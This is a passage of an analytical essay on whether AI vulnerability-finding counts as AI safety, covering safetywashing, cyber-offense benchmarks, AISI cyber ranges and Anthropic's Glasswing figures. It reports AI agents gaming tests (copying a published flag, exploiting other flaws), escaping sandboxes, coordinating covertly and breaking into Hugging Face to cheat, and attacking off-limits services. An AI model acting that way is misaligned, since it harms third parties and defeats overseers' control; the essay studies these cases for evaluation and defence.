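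There may also be too little time to build good defenses. Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, says the criticism he found most compelling came from the AI safety community. These critics would be happy to build defenses if powerful AI were 50 years away, but they think it may be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. On that schedule, the world would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. In response, Buterin discusses regulation he would support in addition to defense. He would start with legal liability and, if that proved insufficient, would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

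The second premise is only that exploitable software is *a* main route to harm, so none of this refutes it. Making software more secure would help even if other routes remained. Software flaws at AI developers can also open some of those other routes. Suppose a model knows a great deal about biology, and its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. A thief who breaks into the developer's computers and copies the model can often remove that training cheaply, as Bernardi and colleagues note. The later harm would be biological, but a software flaw might have made it possible, so fixing that flaw would protect people against more than cyberattacks.

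These objections do rule out a stronger conclusion that people sometimes draw from the premise, that good enough defenses would make restrictions on AI unnecessary. The share of the total danger that comes through exploitable software is uncertain and depends heavily on which threats one fears. It could be most of the danger for someone worried mainly about attacks on hospitals and power grids, but it might be a small part for someone worried about a superintelligent system with its own aims, since such a system could presumably find other ways to achieve them.

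### Compared with what would have happened anyway

The third premise is about net effects, which can be much smaller than even an accurate count of repairs suggests. Suppose a model finds ten flaws in the guest book. An ordinary fuzzer would have found six of them in the same month. Libraries install the fixes for three of the others in time. Thieves learn about the last flaw from its fix and exploit it at several libraries that haven't updated. The net benefit is the protection from three repairs, minus the harm the thieves did with the last flaw.

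One objection to counting this work as AI safety is that the same skill helps attackers. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues anticipated this in 2021. They suspected that research on attack and research on defense would overlap less than in the past, and they advised researchers to keep to techniques that are "clearly defensive". A later paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika applied the same condition and excluded automated penetration testers, programs that look for ways to break into a system. Today's vulnerability-finding agents do not obviously meet the condition. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview can exploit flaws as well as find them. The papers that put cyberdefense on the safety agenda therefore give only qualified support to much of the work that companies now describe in those terms.

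Other researchers reject the condition. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders need to know how attacks will happen and can learn this only by developing offensive skill in controlled settings before their adversaries do. They don't expect the technology to favor defenders by default, and they cite work predicting that attackers will gain more from it.

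A maintainer who fixes a flaw gives attackers very little beyond the hint that every published fix contains. A company that trains a model specially to find flaws, and then sells it, gives them a good deal more. How much the model adds to the danger therefore depends largely on whether the skill would exist anyway. If Mythos Preview's skill was a by-product of general progress, as Anthropic's researchers say, using the model for defense does little to help attackers, who could expect to get such models sooner or later, and it gives defenders a head start. If a developer does train for the skill on purpose, the extra danger has to be weighed against the benefits of the defensive work.

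Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the head start might work because the most capable models could find and fix vulnerabilities faster than the weaker models in general circulation could exploit them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that this depends on the size of the gap between the leaders and everyone else, on regulation, and on whether the technology favors attack or defense. If it strongly favors attack, having a better model may not be enough for defenders. Whether easier discovery favors attackers is a large, separate question with its own evidence.

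A second objection is that companies would pay for the work anyway. Browser makers employed security teams long before they had AI agents, and they can lose customers over a vulnerability. If an AI safety organization paid to examine a popular browser, it might only save the browser's owner some money.

The strength of this objection depends on the software. The volunteer who maintains the guest book has no security budget, and the libraries that use her program may each assume that somebody else has checked it. Buterin would strengthen the incentive by making owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, while causing a catastrophe. A library that never updated its server could then owe a very large sum. The proposal makes sense only if owners currently have too little reason to protect their equipment, which seems likely, since most of the damage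 from a hijacked server can fall on other people.

Even if a company would eventually have paid for a fix, getting it a year earlier gives an extra year of protection. That year could matter a lot if AI-assisted attackers become common during it. Sandbrink and colleagues make this point about relative timing. But an extra year of protection against one flaw deserves much less than the full credit that announcements tend to claim.

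### When a safety measure tracks general ability

A third objection is that models get better at finding flaws as they get better at everything else. If so, calling it safety work may only relabel ordinary progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety, and they propose a way to check for it. Hendrycks, who led the 2021 paper that listed cyberdefense as a safety problem, is also the last author of *Safetywashing*.

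For this test, Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. Each model's value on this combination is its *capabilities score*. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results, so it summarizes those results fairly well.

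The next step is to rank the models by capabilities score, rank them again by a safety benchmark, and compare the two orders with Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models come first, second, third and fourth in capability, and first, second, fourth and third in safety. Two of the models have a difference of 1, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical orders give 100%, and exactly opposite orders give −100%.

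For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college-admission tests that measure much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. They treat anything below 40% as low. If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general ability, the benchmark is probably measuring that ability, and a developer could score higher just by training a larger model. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. A low correlation shows that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, but not that the benchmark is good.

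The cybersecurity benchmark tested models on knowledge that could help an attacker. Ren and colleagues inverted the scores, so a model scored higher for knowing less. The inverted scores had a correlation of −86.0% with model capability, which means that more capable models tended to know more of the dangerous material.

Inverting a score reverses the ranking, so with the original scores the correlation would be +86.0%. A developer could take the same questions, rename them a test of *defensive* security knowledge, and announce that its new model was safer because it answered more of them correctly. The models and answers would be the same, but higher scores would now count as evidence of safety instead of danger. The scores would also correlate with general ability more strongly than scores on one college-admission test correlate with scores on the other.

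Ren and colleagues did not test whether models could find real vulnerabilities, and the models they studied are now old. But the number of flaws a model finds would very probably correlate highly with its general ability too, especially if Anthropic's researchers are right that the skill comes from general progress. A developer that reports twice as many findings from its new model has shown that the model is more capable. Under the rule that Ren and colleagues recommend, the developer should not call this improved safety unless safety has improved more than general ability.

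The test applies to measurements of models, and the guest book isn't a model, so the test doesn't show that the repairs are worthless. Ren and colleagues say that performance and security are easier to tell apart in ordinary computer systems, where making a program faster does not make it look more secure. The added check protects the library's visitors regardless of how the model became able to suggest it.

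A fairer measure of the defensive work would take the model's ability as given and look at what people did with it. Ren and colleagues took a similar approach to calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. One popular measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy, and its correlation with accuracy among language models was 95.5%. The correlation for a measure of calibration error alone was 20.1%. The number of vulnerabilities found similarly mixes the defensive work with the model's ability. Alternatives include the share of those vulnerabilities that users patched before attackers exploited them, and how much more a given model helps defenders than attackers. Both would be harder to measure than a total, and the second would require testing the model with both groups.

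Ren and colleagues also advise safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will solve anyway. By that standard, safety researchers probably do not need to make models better at finding flaws. They might do more good by working on the slower steps, such as checking reports and getting fixes installed, which depend on volunteers and librarians as well as models.

### Purpose, effect and proof of safety

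People who describe this work as AI safety may mean any of three things:

- The work has a safety purpose.
- The work has a safety effect.
- The work shows that the model, or the company that made it, is safe.

The motive behind security work does not determine whether it reduces harm. Some of the people who sent bogus reports to cURL may have wanted to help, but the project's developers still had to spend time on the reports. A freelancer who reports the guest book's flaw only to collect a reward protects the visitors just as well as a researcher who worries about AI. The commercial motives of browser makers and AI companies are therefore no reason to deny that their repairs reduce harm.

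The third claim doesn't follow from the first two, even when both are true. Repairs are evidence of what a model can do when someone asks it to find flaws in a program. Whether the model is safe depends on other things, such as what it does when its instructions are unclear or come from a malicious person, or when breaking a rule would help it finish a task.

Ren and colleagues have some evidence that models with more knowledge of ethics don't always behave better. On a test of whether models recognize everyday moral considerations, the correlation with general ability was 82.2%. On a test of sycophancy, where a higher score means the model is less inclined to repeat the user's opinion, it was −66.8%. More capable models thus tended to be better at recognizing moral considerations but more sycophantic. Neither test involved security, and the researchers warn against relying on the distinction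 between knowledge and conduct without measuring each case. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model will behave well because it gives good answers or writes good patches.

The better a model is at finding vulnerabilities, the more the missing evidence about its behavior matters. A model that cannot break into anything does limited damage if it ignores its instructions. If Mythos Preview can do what Anthropic says it can, it could do serious damage by ignoring them, so people should want stronger evidence about its behavior than they would for a weaker model. Its long list of repaired flaws is, if anything, a reason to ask for that evidence.

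Similar caution applies to judging the company. Ren and colleagues describe how research can gain a reputation for safety just because a safety team published it, and how companies can use safety metrics that rise with general ability to appear responsible. This does not show that any particular security program is a publicity exercise. A company that keeps a valuable model off the open market loses sales, which is some evidence that it takes the danger seriously. The evidence is weak because a restricted release also brings attention and close relationships with large customers. How the company guards its models and how it responds when a test goes badly would be better evidence of whether it is safe.

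### Four cases

Suppose a developer gives a restricted model to a browser maker, which uses it to find and fix several hundred flaws. The purpose is defensive, and the work plausibly has an effect, because a browser may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom will receive the fixes automatically. The size of the effect depends on what the browser maker's staff and tools would have found without the model, and on how long attackers must wait for a comparable one. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses the term "differential access" for giving defenders favorable access to AI, and describes approaches that range from promoting access to denying it by default. The arrangement fits the defensive half of Buterin's proposal better than the democratic half, since a private company decides who counts as a defender and may leave out the maintainer of the guest book.

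If the developer then sells the same model to everyone, the maintainer can finally use it, but so can the thief. In Bernardi and colleagues' terms, the browser's repairs were adaptation, which takes the diffusion of a capability as given. The sale changes that diffusion. The repairs happened without the sale, so the developer cannot use them to justify it. It would have to show that the additional defenders will prevent more harm than the additional attackers cause. That might be true, particularly if similar models are already available elsewhere or if the developer blocks most malicious requests, but the evidence for it has to come from what happens after the sale.

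A developer that uses the model to find flaws in the systems where it stores its own models has a stronger case for calling the work AI safety. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues wrote that models unsuitable for proliferation must run on secure computers. The work supports the restriction in the first case, since limiting access to a model achieves little once somebody has stolen it. If an intruder could alter the model, protection against tampering also helps with safety in the narrow sense, because it prevents a change in the model's behavior. The developer would do some of this work for commercial reasons, but probably not enough, because the public might suffer most of the harm from a theft. More secure storage would not stop someone from distilling the model through its answers, or remove harmful aims that the model already has.

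Whether repairing flaws in AI-written code counts as a safety gain depends on the starting point. Suppose a library replaces its old guest book program, which had one vulnerability, with one written by an AI system. The new program has five vulnerabilities, and a second model finds and fixes four. The repair makes the new program safer, but the library still has one vulnerability, as it did before the replacement. A company that sells both models could report the four repairs as a contribution to safety, and the figure would be accurate, but the library bought the second model largely to undo the effects of the first. Two models from the same company may also tend to overlook the same mistakes, so the remaining flaw could be one that neither notices.

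This case still fits the narrow sense of AI safety better than the others do. Nobody attacked the coding model or asked it for insecure code. The flaws came from its own unintended behavior, as accidents do in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition. Training the coding model to include the missing check would be AI safety work in both senses, and it would leave the second model with fewer flaws to repair.

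## Testing how well a model finds and exploits vulnerabilities

Arguments about whether a model helps defenders or attackers more depend on what the model can do. Several kinds of test are designed to measure this, and they differ mainly in how much of an attack they cover. The table shows what a model would have to do in each kind of test if the target were the library's guest book.

| Kind of test | The task | What success leaves open |
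|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw | Given a description of the missing check, write a message that triggers the fault | Whether the model could have found the flaw, or used it for anything |
| Building an exploit | Given a message that triggers the fault, write a program that reliably extracts a chosen visitor's address | Whether the model could have found the flaw |
| Puzzle competition | Find a secret text in a small program that somebody made vulnerable on purpose | Whether the model can cope with large, real software |
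| Simulated network | Starting from one computer, reach the membership records on another | Whether it would work with a security team watching |
| Search for unknown flaws | Given only the code, find whatever is wrong with it | How many flaws the model missed |

### Reproducing a known flaw

*CyberGym* (2025), the Berkeley test that also turned up new bugs in open-source projects, contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities. An agent receives a program's code and a written description of one flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. In 2025, the best combinations of model and agent software succeeded about 20% of the time.

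That score is now out of date. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, but some of its flaws came without inputs that trigger them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the missing inputs and then checked each one by hand. Writing such inputs, a task that most agents failed in 2025, had become a routine step in preparing another test.

Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence of a model's ability than it seems, because the description tells the agent what kind of mistake to look for. The flaws are also public, so a model may have read about them or seen the fixes during training. Test designers can reduce this second problem by choosing recent flaws. One of the browser flaws that Wang and colleagues used became known in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's training data ended, and GPT-5.4 still built a working exploit for it. This shows that a model can succeed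 without having seen the answer, but it doesn't show how often the other models did so.

### From a crash to an exploit

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object to tests that treat a crash as the final goal. *ExploitBench* uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and Edge that runs the programs in web pages. Each agent receives a description of the flaw and the official fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of time or money so that a slow or expensive service doesn't count against the model.

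The test divides the work into 16 steps, grouped in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the agent only has to make V8 run the faulty code. In the second, it has to trigger a fault that doesn't occur in the repaired version. In the third, it has to gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage, and in the fourth, over memory outside the sandbox. In the fifth, it has to take over the program and run code of the attacker's choice. Software checks every step, often by setting a fresh random challenge, so an agent gets no credit for just claiming success.

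The eight publicly available models in the May 2026 results routinely reached the faulty code and often caused a crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, and it did so on one flaw. Claude Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. A test that counted only crashes would have made these models look much more alike.

Hints made little difference to Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that it averaged 9.55 out of 16 steps alone and 9.90 with occasional hints. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30 alone, using OpenAI's own agent software, and 5.51 with hints. But the Mythos runs cost about $36,428 in total, or roughly $300 each, while GPT-5.5's cost about $25 each. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*, Brumley warned that a model that succeeds against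 a browser won't necessarily do as well against a web application.

"ExploitGym" covers a wider range of software, with 898 flaws from ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a secret text, called a flag, from a place it has no permission to read. In May 2026, with standard protections switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. The other four models each succeeded on 15 or fewer.

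These counts exclude many flags that agents obtained by exploiting a different flaw from the one they were given. Counting all flags, the two leading models were nearly level, with 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. Sometimes an agent found a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases, it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for another. A different flaw can serve an attacker just as well, but exploiting it doesn't show a maintainer how dangerous the assigned one is. Some of these substitutes may not be new discoveries either, since agents may already have information about flaws in old versions of software.

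To separate the two cases, Wang and colleagues had AI judges read the record of each successful run. People also assessed 58 runs. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, while one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. Only the Claude judge assessed the Mythos Preview runs, so Mythos Preview's count of 157 may be a few too high. Mythos Preview also received slightly different instructions from the other models, so the comparison is a little less exact.

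Wang and colleagues had switched off protections that are standard on real machines. When they repeated the successful attempts with these protections on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other models had no successes left.

The newest score is for GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Mythos Preview's 157 successes in May amount to 17.5%. OpenAI reported its figures itself and may have used different time limits or settings from those of Wang and colleagues, so comparing its two models is probably more reliable than comparing them with Mythos Preview.

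### Time, money and willingness

A score also depends on how long the testers let an agent work. Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six for two models. Opus 4.6 had almost stopped making progress after half an hour, at about 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour. Across both time limits, the models together succeeded on 239 flaws, compared with 157 for the best single model in two hours. Someone who runs several models for longer could therefore do better than any one published score suggests.

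Some low scores reflect a model's unwillingness to attempt a task or keep trying more than a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on only seven flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and its records show that it often stopped early after judging a flaw unusable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Different instructions might have changed both results.

Developers' safety filters affect the results even more. Wang and colleagues got their main results through special research access, with the filters switched off. When they turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The filters stopped 88.2% of its attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest never got past preliminary exploration. Wang and colleagues used the default instructions and didn't try to get around the filters, so this result describes an ordinary customer who asks plainly. The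 result without filters applies to a stolen model or a customer with special access. A determined attacker's results would fall somewhere between the two.

### Puzzle competitions

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, contestants attack deliberately vulnerable programs and submit the flag hidden in each one. These puzzles suited early tests of AI agents because they were ready-made and had clear answers. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles in one collection.

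A correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 puzzles. The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of these, the record showed an actual attack on the target. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the answer by reasoning, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

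In most of the unsupported cases (151), the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it. In 17, the agent recalled or looked up the answer. In one of the lookups, a network fault kept Claude Opus 4.8 from reaching its target. It found the organizers' published solution online and copied the flag, and the scoring system recorded a success.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags obtained through an observed attack, the models' scores fell by 17.4% to 22.6% (probably percentage points, judging by the totals). The order of the models also changed, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the old and new rankings. The stricter count also excludes legitimate solutions, such as breaking a cipher by reasoning alone, so shortcuts account for only part of the drop. AI judges classified the solutions. In a sample of 92 cases, security researchers agreed with 93.5% of the judges' verdicts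 that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of their verdicts that no exploit had been demonstrated.

Harder puzzles did not produce more reliable evidence. Agents recovered the fewest flags on Cybench, yet 31.0% of those flags were unsupported, the highest share of the four sets. Milner and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in which agents solved 14.4% of the puzzles in a reused collection but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. The live puzzles may have been harder, but another obvious possibility is that the agents were already familiar with the reused ones.

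### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began by adapting public capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles. Ghanem explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the institute had moved to building its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because the puzzles were too simple and gave little evidence of how a model would cope with defensive monitoring.

Long attacks are hard even for an agent that is good at each step. An agent that succeeds at each step 97% of the time, with no retries, completes a 32-step attack in only about 38% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it completes 72%. Real agents can often retry a step, but the arithmetic explains how a model can score well on separate tasks and still rarely finish an attack, and how a small gain in reliability can greatly improve the result.

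AISI's results show this gap. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%. Yet only GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had by then finished The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network.

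Mythos Preview was the first model to finish that range, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's May update, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts in its first evaluation and 3 of 10 in the May update. Luck matters with so few attempts, since two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, gave better evidence of progress. The newer Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

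The attacker starts with access to the network in these ranges. The ranges also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It claimed only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

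In July, AISI reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. The comparison covered progress only up to February 2026, and AISI did not predict from it that open models would soon match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger protections and no planted weaknesses. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports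 that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would get through.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) covers tests of three OpenAI models on a hardened cyber range, with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the target in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

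A configuration error in the range let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the researchers' explanation that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore show what these models can do from inside such a network, but not whether they could have got in from outside. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is less affected, assuming that model had the same advantage. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version of the range.

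Other conditions made the range easier than a well-run company's network. It had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, responding to what the models did. One Windows safeguard was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could have improved the results, according to Help Net Security.

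AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, puts this help, called uplift, at the center of testing for dangerous capabilities. It recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinate tests that compare what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without a model. A model that finishes Zero Energy might only make an expert team faster, while it might give a novice an ability they never had. A test in which the model works alone can't distinguish between these two effects.

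### The length of tasks a model can complete

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. Studies of this kind usually define length as the time a skilled person would need, which puts a short puzzle and a long intrusion on one scale. Researchers can then estimate how quickly models progress to tasks twice as long.

In May 2026, AISI put the doubling time "on the order of months, not years", and progress was already faster than it had projected. AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Such revisions matter because the effect compounds. If a model can handle one-hour tasks today, models will handle eight-hour tasks in two years if the length doubles every eight months, and 64-hour tasks if it doubles every four.

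AISI warned in May that the trend doesn't show how the pace will change, when models will reach particular levels of ability, or how they will perform against defended systems. Tests can also be too easy to measure a model's full ability. GPT-6.2 Astra finished the hardest range on every attempt, so the result sets only a minimum for its ability.

### Searching for unknown flaws

The most realistic test of discovery is to give a model real software and see what it finds. *CyberGym* reports that its agents found 34 zero-days, up from 15 in early accounts of the project, and 18 past patches that had not fully fixed the flaw. A model can't find these by remembering a published answer.

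When a model searches real software for unknown flaws, nobody knows how many there are to find. OpenAI says that its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, after several generations of earlier models had examined the browser. Those 81 could be most of the flaws that remained or a small part of them. The earlier searches had evidently missed many flaws, so a model's failure to find more is weak evidence that a program is safe. Counts also depend on how much computing power the searchers use and which programs they choose.

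*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the whole sequence of finding a flaw, proving that it exists and writing a patch, using 920 real flaws from 139 projects. Because the testers know about these flaws in advance, they can calculate what share an agent finds. However, the flaws are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

Simulated networks can also reveal unknown flaws if they contain real products. The industrial security company Dragos tested a model on a mock power plant and gave it almost no information. According to Dragos's Rob T. Lee, the model found two zero-days in real engineering software. Lee's account describes one trial, and it appeared in an OpenAI announcement as a statement from a partner.

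None of these results shows much about how useful a model is in daily work. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government article about trying AI models in public-sector cyber defense, cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

### Tests that entered real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. By OpenAI's preliminary account, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

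There had been warning signs weeks earlier. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI accidentally gave models in training some impossible tasks, and the models used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat, although nobody had told them to attack anything. OpenAI noticed only when this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the attack on Hugging Face.

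Although the test was meant to measure the model's ability, the incident is mainly evidence about its behavior. No person asked for the break-in, so it counts as a failure of AI safety even in the narrow sense. CSIS mentions other advanced models that escaped controlled cyber tests soon afterward. In August, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, responded to "recent incidents" of unsanctioned actions on the open internet. He called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected, and said that detecting an incident afterward would not be enough.

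An isolated test environment is itself software, so a model that is good at finding flaws may be able to break it. OpenAI has since confirmed this in controlled tests, where agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models escaped isolated virtual environments and ran code on the computers hosting them. The company says it used the findings to patch software and tighten network restrictions. A test of a strong model therefore needs several independent barriers and someone watching who can stop the test. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off and monitored the models' actions separately. Turning off the internet also makes scores more trustworthy, because an agent can't look up a published solution.

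Testers should check that each task has a solution, because an impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for a way around it. They should also keep the answers out of the agent's reach. If an agent cheats, they should investigate the cheating as a warning about the model, as well as discarding the affected score.

Tests could also measure whether agents stay within their limits. Nie and colleagues point out that success at a task doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its assigned scope or respected the permissions on its tools. OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that includes a service the agent is not supposed to attack. GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in 99.93% of runs without special safety instructions, and in all runs with them. That is a good result, but one escape was enough to reach Hugging Face, and the rate without the instructions is about seven violations in every 10,000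 runs.

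## What models have found in real software, and how the claims hold up

The companies that build the models also publish many of the figures on what those models find in real software. Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic lets selected partners use its restricted Mythos models, has an unusually detailed public record. Anthropic searched open-source projects itself and publishes a running tally of the flaws found, part of which outsiders can check. The partners separately searched their own systems and told Anthropic how many flaws they had found, but outsiders can check almost none of those figures.

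### The open-source figures of May 2026

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows what happened to the findings that the model itself rated high or critical.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| All findings, of any severity | 23,019 | – |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 26.9% |
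| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28.2% |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real, and still high or critical | 1,094 | 68.9% |

The first number is a count of candidates, which Anthropic's glossary *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or hypotheses that the model produced before anyone checked them. The 26.9% is therefore based only on the model's assessment of its own work.

People had time to check only 28.2% of the findings. Six outside security firms did nearly all of the checking, and Anthropic doesn't say how they chose which findings to check. Anthropic applied the overall success rate (1,094 of 1,752, or 62.4%) to all 6,202 findings and projected that the search had already turned up "nearly 3,900" serious flaws. That projection is reasonable if the firms picked at random, but if they started with the most convincing reports, the success rate for the rest will be lower.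 If it were 40%, for example, the total would still be about 2,900 serious flaws.

The 90.6% rate is the most impressive figure in the table, considering that fewer than 5% of the reports cURL received in 2025 described real security problems. But Anthropic's definition of a real finding includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A flaw in a part of the guest book that every library has switched off could count. The rate also doesn't cover the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, or the flaws it missed.

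The checkers downgraded 493 of the 1,587 real flaws (last row), nearly a third. So about nine in ten of the findings the model rated serious were real, but only about six in ten were both real and serious.

The same update has a second count, which starts from reports sent to maintainers. By Anthropic's estimate, it had reported 530 high or critical flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them, or 14.2%. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting to be reported. These two groups add up to more than the 1,094 flaws in the table's last row, so the 530 can't be a later stage of the table's count. One reason for the mismatch is that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send findings without checking them first. Anthropic had sent 1,129 such reports, and it counted 175 of them as high or critical based only on the model's assessment.

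The repair rate was 14.2%, but the reports that hadn't led to fixes may still be correct. Most maintainers had had the reports for less than the customary 90 days, many were overloaded, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that came without a public notice. Dividing the 75 fixes by all 23,019 findings gives 0.3%, but that figure means little because maintainers had not yet seen most of those findings.

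Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, quotes a total of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities in 281 projects, of which 97 had been fixed. The fixes covered 75 of the 530 serious flaws (14%) and 22 of the 1,066 less serious ones (2%). Maintainers may have been fixing the serious flaws first. But nobody had checked about 950 of the less serious reports, so maintainers may instead have acted faster on reports that arrived with a person's confirmation.

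### The claim of 129,000 flaws

Anthropic made a much larger claim on October 6, when it announced an expansion of its Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security staff models with fewer restrictions. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, and that Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source code by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws, about a quarter, were rated high or critical.

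The two totals measure different things. The partners found their flaws in their own systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). A company can test a finding directly in its own code and gains little by accepting a false one, so its judgment is some evidence that the finding is real. But outsiders can't see most of that code, and the partners may not all count the same way. If a company ran forty copies of the guest book, it could count the missing check as one vulnerability or as forty.

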